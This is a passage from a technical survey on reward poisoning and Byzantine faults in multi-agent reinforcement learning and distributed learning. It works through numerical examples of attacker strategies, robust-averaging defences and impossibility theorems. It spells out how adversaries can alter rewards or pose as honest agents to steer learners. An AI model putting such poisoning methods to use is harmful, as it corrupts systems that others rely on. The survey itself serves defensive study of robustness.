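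In a game with H steps, an action's value also depends on the rewards expected later. The attacker therefore works backwards from the last step, computing a lower and an upper bound on each action's value. Uncertainty accumulates over the steps, and Wu, McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem has a solution if ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ for every joint action. With rewards between −4 and 4 and a standard 95% confidence bound, 23 records of each joint action are enough in the two-agent example. If the dataset lacks some joint action entirely, some learners cannot be forced to follow the target policy by any change to the rewards. More data therefore make the attack feasible, but also give the attacker more records to edit.

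An attacker who poisons each learner separately with a single-agent method can end up changing rewards unnecessarily. Wu, McMahan and colleagues give a game in which agent 1 earns 3 or 1 from its first action and 2 or 0 from its second, depending on the other agent's action. The first action is better by 1 in both cases, so an attacker who wants agent 1 to take it need not do anything. A single-agent method, however, ignores the other agent's action and pools the rewards. If the data contain nine rewards of 1 and one of 3 for the first action, and nine rewards of 2 and one of 0 for the second, the averages are 1.2 and 1.8, and the attacker would alter the rewards to make the first action look better.

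An attack can also need a smaller change when the learner ignores the other agent. In the game with rewards of 4 and 3, the pooled averages are 2 for A and 1.5 for B, and a total change of 3 gives B a lead of 1. That is less than the change of 5, but it works only on a learner who ignores the other agent. If the attacker uses the 3 to raise B's reward against A from 0 to 3, a learner who looks at joint actions still prefers A when the other agent plays A, by 4 to 3.

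Dominance requires more poisoning in large groups. With n agents and A actions each, every agent faces Aⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' actions, and the attacker may have to close a gap in each. Four agents with two actions each have 32 such combinations in total, and ten agents have 5,120. Wu, McMahan and colleagues construct datasets on which the smallest successful attack grows at this exponential rate. They knew of no defence for the offline multi-agent setting.

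### Using the attacker's thrift against it

A single learner can use the attacker's preference for small changes as evidence about the true rewards. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) set no limit on how much the attacker can change the rewards, but assume it makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that lets its target policy beat every other deterministic policy by a set margin. The learner knows the transition probabilities and the poisoned rewards but not the true ones.

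An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops once the target policy beats every alternative by the required margin. The attacker may have made an alternative look worse if it trails by exactly this margin, but had no reason to if it trails by more. The learner can therefore work out which true rewards could have led to the ones it sees, and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

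Suppose action A truly earns 4 and action B earns 0, and the attacker wants B to appear better by 1. The smallest change that does this lowers A's reward to 1.5 and raises B's to 2.5. A naive learner picks B and earns 0. A learner who knows the attacker's margin sees that B leads by exactly 1 and infers that the true rewards are 1.5 + x for A and 2.5 − x for B, where x is at least 0. If it chooses B more than half the time, its earnings can be arbitrarily low, because x could be large. Its best worst-case policy is to choose each action half the time, which earns 2 on average for every x.

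Banihashem and colleagues prove in general that such a policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. It may still fall well short of the best policy, which earns 4 here, and in some environments it can even do worse than the attacker's target. They also consider a learner that knows only an upper bound on the margin. The defense assumes that the attacker changes the rewards only as much as needed to give its target a margin within that bound. In the example, if the attacker gave B a lead larger than the assumed bound, the learner would see no sign of an attack and would choose B.

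### TD learning when a fraction of the rewards is false

Another kind of defence assumes a limit on the fraction of false samples and makes no assumption about the attacker's goal. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) applies Huber's model to policy evaluation by one learner. At each step, the reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from the adversary. The learner always observes the true states.

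Ordinary TD(0) has no protection against poisoned rewards. If the adversary's reward for each state is fixed, TD(0) converges to (1 − ε) times the correct parameters plus ε times the fixed point for the adversary's rewards. The adversary can move this limit anywhere by making those rewards large enough. This is how one false reward in a hundred doubled the shared value from 25 to 50.

Their algorithm, Robust-TD, uses the fact that rewards enter the update only through b = E[r φ(s)]. It estimates each component of b from the whole history:

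- It takes only every τ-th value, with τ large enough that the values are nearly independent.
- It divides these values into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the averages.
- If the resulting vector is implausibly large, it uses zero instead.
- It makes the usual TD step, with this estimate in place of the latest reward term.

With ε = 0.01 and a long history, the prescribed buckets hold about eight values each, so about 92% of the buckets contain no false reward, and the median comes from this clean majority. For agent 4, whose true reward is always 4, the median is 4 whether the false rewards are 1,004 or a billion.

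When true rewards are random, some error remains. Maity and Mitra prove that the expected squared distance from the correct parameters falls roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of steps, towards a floor proportional to ε. The floor does not depend on the size of the false rewards. They also prove that for any estimator, there is an environment where the error is at least of order ρ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least ½, where ρ² now bounds the variance of the true rewards. The square of this bound is also proportional to ε, so no method can do fundamentally better.

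A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a learner sees a reward of 10 once in a hundred steps and 0 otherwise. The tens could be genuine, in which case the rewards have mean 0.1 and variance close to 1. Or the genuine rewards could all be 0, with the tens planted by an adversary with ε = 0.01. Both cases produce identical data, so more data cannot help the learner tell them apart. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 1 if the tens are genuine and 0 if they were planted.

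The guarantee requires the learner to know ε, bounds on the mean and variance of the true rewards, and how quickly the starting state stops affecting the distribution of later states. The floor is higher when some states are rare. The guarantee also requires ε to be below ½, so it doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies every reward of agent 4. Taking a median would not help in that case, because the agent's record would contain no true rewards.

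### False rewards and false states in Q-learning

Maity and Mitra extended their work from policy evaluation to Q-learning in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025). They obtained an error of about 1/√T plus a term of order √ε, and proved that the √ε is unavoidable. However, the corruption term in their upper bound also grew in inverse proportion to how often the learner visited the rarest state-action pair, and their lower bound did not show that this dependence was necessary.

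*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) presents a newer algorithm that removes the discrepancy. The algorithm collects a long batch of data, computes robust averages for every state-action pair, and only then updates all the estimates together. The adversary can also falsify the observed next state. False rewards contribute an error of order √ε/(1 − γ) and false next states one of order ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the fraction of rewards or next states that are corrupted. The error from false states shrinks faster as ε falls because a false state can only make the learner look up the wrong entry in its own table, and the algorithm keeps those entries within known limits, whereas a false reward can be any number and a true one may also be very large. However, the error from false states grows faster as γ approaches 1. Ignoring constants,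 the two terms are equal at ε = 0.01 when γ = 0.9, and above that rate false states contribute more error.

These guarantees hold for tables of values and, in the 2026 analysis, for independently drawn states. The robust average also requires ε below about 1/12, although the model allows values up to ½. In simulations of a grid world with 100 states and 40 actions, the new method stayed near the correct values even with ε = 0.2, which is above this limit, while ordinary Q-learning did not.

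A more important assumption is that samples are corrupted at random, so the adversary chooses what to insert but not which samples to replace. If it could choose the samples, a corruption limit of 1% would let it replace every record of a state-action pair that made up 1% of the data.

### Attackers who choose which records to replace

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who inspects a stored dataset and replaces any fraction ε of the records, including their states and actions. The data come from a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and the learner looks for a Nash equilibrium. The paper measures failure by the suboptimality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply.

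How well a learner can do depends on coverage, meaning which behaviour the data contain. Even without an attacker, the learner needs data on more than the equilibrium, because it must also know what each player would get by deviating. Nika and colleagues call this requirement "low relative uncertainty", which roughly means that the data cover the equilibrium and every pair of strategies in which only one player departs from it. Uniform coverage is a stronger condition that requires data in every direction of the feature space. The table gives the part of the gap that corruption causes, up to logarithmic factors, for H steps and d features.

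| Coverage that the data must have | What the attacker may change | Gap due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, after the attack | Whole records | H²dε |
| Equilibrium and one-sided deviations, after the attack | Rewards and next states | H²dε |
| Equilibrium and one-sided deviations, before the attack only | Whole records | H²d^(3/2)√ε |
| The same, with no feature vector too close to zero | Whole records | H²d³ε |

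No algorithm can guarantee a gap of smaller order than Hdε, so the first two results have the best possible dependence on ε and are only a factor of H above this lower bound. Their condition is hard to check because an attacker would naturally remove the records that coverage depends on. The last two results require coverage only of the original data, but their guarantees have a worse dependence on either ε or d.

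Tests with neural networks suggest that changes to states are also the harder problem in practice. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that even algorithms built for corrupted data fail when the observations, or several parts of the record together, are false. On standard benchmarks, training that favours solutions insensitive to small parameter changes improved both an algorithm built for corrupted data and a general-purpose offline one.

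Learners must usually know ε. Nika and colleagues extend a single-agent impossibility result from Zhang and others (2022) to multiple agents. The result applies when coverage is not uniform. The same dataset can be a clean record of one game and a corrupted record of another, and a learner who does not know ε cannot tell which game produced it. Therefore, however small ε is, any algorithm that succeeds on clean data has a gap of at least ½ on one of the two games with probability at least ¼.

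## Can corrupted messages and corrupted rewards imitate each other?

A Byzantine agent can exactly imitate an agent with poisoned rewards. Suppose an attacker makes agent 4 in the four-agent example read a reward of 0 instead of 4. Agent 4 still follows the algorithm, so in each round it sends w + α(0 − 0.1w), where w is its current estimate. A Byzantine agent that received the true reward of 4 could compute the same number, send it to everyone and combine incoming messages as prescribed. The other three agents would receive the same messages in both cases.

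The argument works for any false rewards at up to f agents. Every run with false rewards at f agents is also a possible run with f Byzantine senders, so a guarantee that holds for arbitrary messages from f agents also holds when those agents have false rewards. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) states the same relationship for supervised learning, in which machines fit a model to labelled examples. Impossibility results carry over in the opposite direction, so if no algorithm can cope with false rewards at f agents, none can cope with f Byzantine senders.

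The guarantee covers only the average reward of the other agents, which is 2 in the example and gives a value of 20. No defence against false senders recovers agent 4's true reward, so none can guarantee the original team value of 25. The argument also assumes a fixed policy. If agent 4 were improving its policy, false rewards would change its actions and therefore everyone's experience, which the message-only model of Hairi and colleagues does not allow.

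### What false rewards cannot reproduce

An agent with poisoned rewards still follows the algorithm, so it sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. No choice of rewards can make it send −100 to one neighbour and 100 to another.

Limits on the rewards also limit the messages. Suppose all rewards in the example lie between −4 and 4, the estimates start at zero and the step size α is at most 1. The local step turns w into (1 − 0.1α)w + 0.1α·(10r), a weighted average of the old estimate and ten times the reward. If w lies between −40 and 40, the result does too, and averaging estimates in that range keeps them there, so a message of 100 never appears.

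The effect on the final answer is smaller still. The fixed point is linear in the rewards, so under plain averaging with doubly stochastic weights, false rewards at f of N agents, each wrong by at most Δ, move the value of any state by at most

fΔ / (N(1 − γ)).

This bound holds when the agents can represent every value exactly. With linear features, the same bound applies to the root-mean-square change over the stationary distribution. In the example, changing agent 4's reward from 4 to 0 lowers the team value from 25 to 15, and changing it to −4 lowers the team value to 5, while a constant false message can move the team value to any number.

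Much of this difference disappears if rewards have no limit. A constant false reward of 34 at agent 4 makes the average reward (1 + 2 + 3 + 34)/4 = 10, which brings every agent's estimate to 100, as a constant message of 100 does when the step size shrinks. An attacker who can watch the estimates and change the reward in every round can make agent 4 send exactly 100 each time. With step size 1/k in round k, the required rewards start at 100, peak at about 174 in round 4 and then fall towards 34. Even with unlimited rewards, the attacker cannot make agent 4 send different values to different neighbours.

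### A small change at every agent

The inclusion also fails when an attacker poisons more than f agents. Adding 0.5 to every agent's reward raises the team value from 25 to 30, even though every agent follows the algorithm and none sends a false message. The outside attacker that Wu, McMahan and colleagues study could corrupt rewards this way.

Under plain averaging, each unit of false reward moves the value by 2.5, whichever agent receives it. The choice of agent matters only if the agents use a defence such as the trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. The attack above adds 2 units in total. If the attacker gives both units to agent 4, the rewards become 1, 2, 3 and 6. The plain average gives a value of 30, but the trimmed mean with f = 1 uses only 2 and 3 and gives 25, so the attack has no effect. If the attacker instead adds 0.5 to each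 agent's reward, the trimmed mean averages 2.5 and 3.5 and also gives a value of 30.

Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agents' order or the gaps between them, so comparing agents cannot reveal the attack. An agent would have to find the false rewards in its own data, and a median such as Maity and Mitra's cannot help when every reward is false.

### When the defence does more harm than the attack

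Suppose the four agents' true rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 11, and none is faulty. Their average is 4, which gives a value of 40. The trimmed mean discards 1 and 11 and gives a value of 20. Under plain averaging, an attacker would have to change the rewards by 8 in total to reduce the value as much, for example by lowering 11 to 3.

The agents also reach 20 if they trim in every round, because in this single-state example they start each round with the same estimate and their messages have the same order as their rewards. For the general case, Hairi and colleagues prove only that the honest agents reach agreement under trimming. The estimate they share may never converge.

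The defence can also cause a larger error than the attack when one agent really is faulty. Suppose agent 1 is faulty. The honest rewards are then 2, 2 and 11, which average 5 and give a correct value of 50. The table lists the values agent 1 can produce.

| What agent 1 can do | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from a constant false reward between 0 and 11 | 37.5 to 65 | 20 to 65 |
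| Send the same constant message, of any size, to everyone | Any value | 20 to 65 |

With a false reward in this range, the largest error is 15 under plain averaging and 30 under trimming. Trimming keeps the same limits against arbitrary messages, from which plain averaging offers no protection. Trimming's larger error under false rewards comes from differences among the honest agents' rewards. If the three honest rewards were all 5, trimming would give exactly 50 whatever reward agent 1 used, while plain averaging would still give anything from 37.5 to 65.

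### Evidence from supervised learning

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove a general version of this trade-off for supervised learning. In their setting, workers send a server gradients, which show how the model should change to fit each worker's data. A fraction δ of the workers have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average, and let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and that average. Up to constants, the lasting error, measured as a squared gradient, is

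- δ²A² for the plain mean, and
- δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean.

The same factors explain the errors of 15 and 30 in the example. The honest rewards are 2, 2 and 11 and the false reward is between 0 and 11, so δ is 1/4 and both A and ξ are 6. The plain mean of the rewards can then be wrong by δA = 1.5 and the trimmed mean by δξ/(1 − 2δ) = 3. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives the two errors.

The plain mean's advantage depends on A being no larger than about ξ. Peng and colleagues show that this holds for softmax regression, a standard classification method, when the workers' data differ enough, because changing a label can change the gradient only by a limited amount. Even then, the paper's title overstates the theoretical result when few workers are faulty. For small δ, the errors of the plain mean and the trimmed mean are of the same order and match the lower bound. The trimmed mean's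 bound becomes much worse only as δ approaches ½.

In the experiments, one of ten workers relabelled each digit b as 9 − b. When each worker had images of only one digit, the plain mean was the most accurate method. But in softmax regression, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules when all workers had similar data.

The same group later removed the server, which brings the setting closer to networked agents. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) find that when agents' data are very different, the error of the best robust rules they consider depends on the largest fraction of poisoned agents in any honest agent's neighbourhood. The error of a doubly stochastic weighted mean depends on the fraction of poisoned agents in the whole network. In one of their ten-agent networks, the neighbourhood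 fraction is 1/3 and the network fraction is 1/10. The weighted mean was again the most accurate method there when the agents' data were very different, while robust rules did better when the data were similar.

A poisoned agent that follows the algorithm also passes on other agents' information, and the benefit of this can outweigh the harm from its false data. In the star network with agent 4 at its centre, Metropolis weights still bring everyone to 15 if agent 4 reads a false reward of 0. If the other three ignored agent 4, they would have no contact with one another and would learn only their private values of 10, 20 and 30. In tests on a line network where the poisoned agent separated the honest ones, Peng and colleagues found that the weighted mean was most accurate when the agents' data were very different.

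Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2024 paper appears to reach the opposite conclusion because it lets a poisoned dataset contain anything, and so puts no limit on A. It proves that f poisoned workers out of n can force an error of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ on any algorithm in a broad gradient-based class. Here ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A method that combines momentum with a trimmed mean achieves this order even against f Byzantine workers. In this setting, the best achievable worst-case error is therefore the same for arbitrary messages as for poisoned data, up to constants. The two results are compatible because the plain mean does well only when the false data is limited.

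### When false data can match false gradients

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives a general counterpart to the false reward of 34. In its setting, each user trains a personal model while a server maintains a shared one. An attacker either reports false gradients or invents a dataset and then follows the protocol. The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a system in which any user with enough honest data obtains the model they want. Under these conditions, if false gradients that converge can bring the shared model to a target, then some invented dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that target, and the converse also holds.

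The first step of the proof is to find a fixed personal model that would pull on the shared model as strongly as the limiting gradient does. The attacker then invents enough data labelled by that personal model for the system to learn that model. In linear regression with a squared penalty on the distance between personal and shared models, one data point is enough. But its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so an outlier check could catch it.

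The theorem also holds without extreme labels in logistic regression, where each label is 1 or −1, because the right pattern of labels can produce arbitrarily large parameters. The equivalence does not carry over to policy evaluation with bounded rewards, because the TD fixed point is linear in the rewards and bounded rewards can move it only a limited distance. It also does not cover inconsistent sending, because each user reports only to the server.

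Byzantine workers can also react to what they observe, while workers with a fixed dataset cannot. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model can change when one honest training example changes. This sensitivity limits how far the model's performance on new data can fall short of its performance on the training data. For convex losses and one robust rule, f poisoned workers out of n add a term of order f/(n − f) to the sensitivity. Byzantine workers add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up a third or more of the workers. In the proof, the Byzantine workers monitor all communication and switch to a huge value as soon as one honest example changes. An attacker who poisons rewards during learning can react too, so the result applies to stored data and not to reward poisoning in general.

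### Is there a counterpart in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning appears to have no direct counterpart to the equivalence theorem or to the comparison between plain and robust averaging, though some work separates the two faults. For example, *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes agents that manipulate their training data from agents that manipulate the policy updates they send to a server.

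The closest experiments are in Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023). *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* studies an attacker who changes what a few agents observe, such as their rewards, within a fixed budget. These agents train on the false observations and send the results to a server. Even with this limit, the attack lowered performance on several simulated control tasks. The paper does not test whether agents that send arbitrary messages could do more damage, or compare plain with trimmed averaging under bounded false rewards. All its agents also learn the same task with the same reward function, so the experiments lack the differences in private rewards that make trimming harmful.

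For policy evaluation, the bound fΔ/(N(1 − γ)) gives a guarantee for plain averaging. A full counterpart would also need a lower bound for trimming and experiments in which agents with different private rewards face both kinds of fault. The table compares the cases for a fixed policy.

| Who or what is corrupted | What stays true | What limits the harm | Which defence applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from up to f agents | All rewards, states and actions; the honest agents' messages | Nothing under plain averaging; in the example, the spread of the honest rewards under trimming | Trimming or another robust way of combining messages |
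| Rewards of up to f agents | The other agents' rewards; every agent follows the algorithm and sends all neighbours the same parameters | The largest possible change to a reward, multiplied by f/(N(1 − γ)) under plain averaging | Plain averaging if false rewards are bounded and honest ones differ widely; trimming if false rewards may be extreme |
| A random minority of an agent's rewards | The rest of its rewards; all states | The fraction of false rewards, once the agent filters its own data | Robust estimation from the agent's own data, which Maity and Mitra prove for a single learner |
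| All rewards of all agents | States and actions; every agent follows the algorithm | Only the attacker's budget or the permitted range of rewards | None that compares agents with one another; Wu, McMahan and colleagues knew of no defence for stored multi-agent data |

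## Why can honest agents not learn their exact average value?

No defence against false messages can recover a Byzantine agent's true rewards, so researchers usually aim only for the honest average, meaning that all honest agents learn the value of the uniform average of their own rewards. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), which studies machines that train a model together through a server, makes the same choice because an average over all machines is not meaningful once some of them are Byzantine. But Hairi and colleagues prove that in policy evaluation, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest agents reach this target if even one agent may be Byzantine.

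### Two correct answers for the same messages

In the four-agent example, the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and f = 1. If agent 1 is Byzantine, the honest agents' rewards are 2, 3 and 4, which average 3, so the correct value is 30. If agent 4 is Byzantine instead, the honest agents' rewards are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the correct value is 20.

The Byzantine agent, whether it is agent 1 or agent 4, can follow the algorithm exactly, taking TD steps with its true reward and sending the results to everyone. The fault model permits this because a Byzantine agent may send anything. Agents 2 and 3 are honest in both cases, and they observe the same states and rewards and receive the same messages, so they compute the same estimates. A correct algorithm would have to bring those estimates to 30 if agent 1 is Byzantine and to 20 if agent 4 is, and it cannot do both. Hairi and colleagues prove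 the general result as Theorem 1. They give each agent i a constant reward of i, so the honest agents' average reward is (n + 2)/2 without agent 1 and n/2 without agent n.

Since learning from experience is random, the estimates are the same only in distribution: actions and state transitions vary from run to run, but with the same probabilities whoever is Byzantine. Hairi and colleagues therefore define success as convergence in mean square, meaning that the expected squared distance from the correct parameters tends to zero. Let w be agent 2's estimate after any number of rounds. Because (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b²,

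(30 − 20)² ≤ 2 E(w − 30)² + 2 E(w − 20)².

The left side is always 100, so in every round at least one of the two expected squared errors is 25 or more, which corresponds to an error of at least 5 in the value. Neither more data nor a randomized algorithm changes this.

The argument requires only one agent that is honest in both situations, so it holds for any group of three or more agents, whether or not n ≥ 3f + 1. Hairi and colleagues prove the theorem for a fully connected network and remark that the same proof covers every other network. The fully connected case is the most favourable because every agent receives messages directly from all the others.

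### Why checking the messages does not help

Nobody sends a false message in either situation. Signatures would only confirm that agent 4 sent its parameters, and a reliable broadcast would only confirm that everyone received the same ones, both of which are already true. Even if the agents published their reward functions with proof that they were genuine, everyone would know that the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but agents 2 and 3 would still not know which three to average. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) makes the same point about workers that estimate regression slopes from different data. Even if each worker reports the complete probability distribution of its data, the average slope of the honest workers remains undetermined.

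Counting every agent's true reward, including those of Byzantine agents, does not solve the problem. The target is then 25 whichever agent is Byzantine. But suppose that agent 4 really earns 8 and sends the messages it would send if it earned 4. The true rewards average 3.5 and the correct value is 35, but agents 1 to 3 see exactly what they would see if agent 4 earned 4 and the correct value were 25. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) use a pair of runs like this one in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*. They give each faulty agent a "true" cost function, the one it would have used if it had not failed, and let it behave as if it had a different one.

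Verified rewards would solve this version of the problem, because the agents would learn that agent 4 earns 8. They would not help in the version with the honest average, because there the agents already know each other's rewards but not which agents are honest.

The usual definition classifies agents by what they are free to do, so an agent can be Byzantine even if it does nothing wrong. If only agents that actually deviate counted as Byzantine, the two situations in the proof would be the same fault-free run, with a correct value of 25. The theorem would still hold, but the proof would have to use false messages. Agent 4 could earn 8 and act as if it earned 4, which makes the honest value 20, or agent 1 could earn 0 and act as if it earned 1, which makes it 30. The messages are again identical. But under this narrower definition, agents that could check each other's rewards would find the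 liar and exclude it, so the claim that no lie detector can help depends on the usual definition.

### The weighted average as a substitute

Since the uniform average is unattainable, Hairi and colleagues relax the target. The honest agents need only learn the value of some weighted average of their rewards,

Σ αᵢ rᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1,

where both sums run over the honest agents. With a single state, this means that the answer must lie within the range of the honest agents' private values, however extreme the Byzantine messages are. With several states the requirement is stricter, because the same weights must apply in all of them. Suppose one honest agent earns 1 in state X and 0 in state Y, and the only other honest agent earns 0 in X and 1 in Y. Rewards of 0 in both states would lie within the honest range for each state, but no weighted average produces them.

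An algorithm could meet this target by giving all the weight to one honest agent, which would defeat the purpose of cooperating. Hairi and colleagues therefore also ask how many honest agents can be guaranteed a positive weight. They call a problem (ν, ξ)-admissible if at least ν of the weights must be at least ξ, for some ξ > 0. By Theorem 2, however small ξ is, no algorithm can guarantee that more than |N| − f weights are at least ξ, where |N| is the number of honest agents.

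Suppose the four agents earn 1, 2, 2 and 4, with f = 1, and the Byzantine agent again follows the algorithm.

| Byzantine agent | Honest rewards | Permitted weighted averages | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 4 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 to 2 | 1.67 |
| Agent 1 | 2, 2, 4 | 2 to 4 | 2.67 |

Agents 2 and 3 cannot tell which row applies, so their answer must be permitted in both. The only average permitted in both is 2, which gives a value of 20. If agent 4 is Byzantine, the weights must satisfy α₁ + 2α₂ + 2α₃ = 2. The weights sum to one, so the left side equals 2 − α₁ and α₁ must be 0. Agent 1's reward therefore has no influence on the result, even though agent 1 is honest. Only |N| − f = 2 of the three honest agents count toward the average.

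The general proof has the same form. A middle group of agents earns f + 1, and every other agent, including agents 1 to f, earns its own number. The only answer that is always permitted is f + 1, so the first f agents must have zero weight. They can be a large share of the honest agents in the smallest group that satisfies n ≥ 3f + 1. With 100 Byzantine agents among 301, for example, the algorithm may have to ignore 100 of the 201 honest ones.

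Honest agents can lose their influence even when nobody is Byzantine, because the others know only the upper bound f on the number of Byzantine agents. If all four agents are honest and earn 1, 2, 2 and 2, the exact value is 17.5. But agents 2 to 4 cannot rule out that agent 1 is Byzantine. If it were, all the honest rewards would be 2 and every weighted average of the honest agents' values would be 20, so the agents have to settle on 20 even when all four are honest.

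The number of positive weights is a poor measure of accuracy. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and agent 4 Byzantine, an answer of 25 is wrong by 5, yet it can be produced with positive weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the honest rewards. The weighted-average target can even increase the worst error. For rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, the required answer of 20 is too high by 3.3 if agent 4 is Byzantine and too low by 6.7 if agent 1 is. An answer of 21.7, halfway between the two correct values, would be wrong by only 5 in either case, but the target forbids it because it exceeds every honest agent's private value when agent 4 is Byzantine. Forbidding it is useful because a rule that always chose the halfway point would answer about 1,680 if agent 4 claimed a reward of 1,000.

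### The precedent in distributed optimisation

Hairi and colleagues model their proofs on results in Su and Vaidya's *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015). In distributed optimisation, each agent has a private cost function and the group looks for the number x with the lowest average cost. Averaging private values is a special case, because if each agent i has private value Vᵢ and cost (x − Vᵢ)², the x with the lowest average cost is the average of the Vᵢ.

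In Su and Vaidya's version of Theorem 1, agent 1 has cost (x + 1)², agent n has cost (x − 1)², and all the others have costs that are lowest at 0. If agent n is faulty, the best x for the honest agents must lie between −1 and 0. If agent 1 is faulty, it must lie between 0 and 1. The other agents cannot tell which of the two is faulty, so they have to choose 0, the only value in both ranges. But the honest agents' average cost is lowest at −1/(n−1) in the first case and 1/(n−1) in the second, so 0 is wrong in both. Hairi and colleagues extend the argument to random data and to parameter vectors.

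Su and Vaidya also show that an algorithm can achieve |N| − f positive weights for costs of a single variable when n > 3f. In one of their algorithms, every agent broadcasts its full cost function through a protocol that ensures all honest agents receive the same list. For each x, the agents discard up to f of the largest positive slopes of the listed functions and up to f of the most negative ones. They choose an x at which the remaining slopes sum to zero. With private values of 10, 20, 20 and 40 and f = 1, this gives 20. At least |N| − f of the resulting weights are no smaller than 1/(2(|N| − f)), which is ¼ in a group of four with one faulty agent. Hairi and colleagues do not prove a matching result for policy evaluation, where their algorithm guarantees only agreement.

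Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) prove in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* that if an algorithm is exact when no agent is faulty, a single adversary can lead it to an answer of the adversary's choice without being detected. The adversary chooses a cost function that would make its preferred answer optimal, then follows the algorithm as if that function were its own. The false reward of 34 that brings the four agents to 100 is an attack of this kind. If agent 4 had really earned 34, the correct answer would have been 100, so an algorithm that is exact without faults must return 100.

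The theorem assumes that the adversary can choose almost any cost function. A known limit on rewards narrows the adversary's options, as it does for an attacker who poisons rewards. With or without that limit, an algorithm that protects the group from a faulty agent posing as an honest one must be inexact in some cases where no agent is faulty. Trimming, for example, is inexact when it discards an honest agent's unusual reward.

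### Two details in the proof

Hairi and colleagues write the fixed point of TD learning as E[r̄ φ(s)], where r̄ is the average reward. That expression is the vector b̄, and the correct fixed point is −A⁻¹b̄. In the example, their formula gives 3 and 2, but the correct values are 30 and 20. Omitting the factor −A⁻¹ does not affect their conclusion, because multiplying different vectors by the same invertible matrix gives different vectors, and A is the same whichever agents are Byzantine, since Byzantine agents act as prescribed. The equations for the weights in Theorem 2 are unaffected for the same reason.

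The proof has a more serious gap in another step. With constant rewards, the two vectors it compares differ by E[φ(s)], the mean feature vector. Hairi and colleagues infer that this vector is non-zero from their assumption that the features are linearly independent, but linearly independent features can have a mean of zero. Suppose there are two equally likely states and a single feature, which equals 1 in one state and −1 in the other. This feature is linearly independent because it is not zero everywhere, but its mean is zero. A constant reward of any size then gives b = 0, so every agent's fixed point is zero and the two situations have the same answer.

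The step is valid whenever the features can represent a constant function. If φ(s)ᵀc = 1 in every state for some vector c, then E[φ(s)]ᵀc = 1, so E[φ(s)] cannot be zero. This covers a table with one entry per state and any feature set that includes a constant.

A different choice of rewards repairs the proof for all linearly independent features. If agent i earns i·φ₁(s) instead of i, where φ₁ is the first feature, the vectors differ by E[φ(s)φ₁(s)]. The first entry of this difference is E[φ₁(s)²], which is positive because φ₁ is not zero in every state and the process keeps returning to every state. In the two-state example, agent i earns i in one state and −i in the other, and the fixed points differ again. The same change repairs the proof of Theorem 2. Both theorems are therefore correct as stated, although the published proof does not establish them for every permitted set of features.

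### What remains possible

The theorems rule out exact answers, and an approximate one may be good enough. Suppose the f lowest-paid agents earn r_lo, the f highest-paid earn r_hi, and either group may be the Byzantine one. The two possible honest values then differ by f(r_hi − r_lo)/((n − f)(1 − γ)), and the unavoidable error is half of that:

f (r_hi − r_lo) / (2(n − f)(1 − γ)).

For the four agents this is 5. If a hundred agents earn between 1 and 4 and one of them may be Byzantine, it is only 0.15. If honest rewards can differ without limit, the error has no limit either, which is why *Robust Distributed Learning* treats bounded heterogeneity as a precondition for any meaningful guarantee.

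Research on distributed training has found the same kind of error floor. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) starts from the problem that a server cannot tell whether a worker whose updates look very different from everyone else's is Byzantine or honest with unusual data. The paper derives an error floor of order δζ², where δ is the fraction of Byzantine workers and ζ² bounds the variance of the honest gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues' bound for poisoned data has the same form. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves its lower bound in a similar way, using two problems that have different solutions but produce the same combined update.

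An example with rewards shows where δζ² comes from. Suppose nine agents earn 2 and the tenth agent earns 12. The honest average is 3 if the tenth agent is honest and 2 if it is Byzantine, so the squared gap is 1. With δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 9, the variance of the ten rewards, δζ² is 0.9, close to the squared gap.

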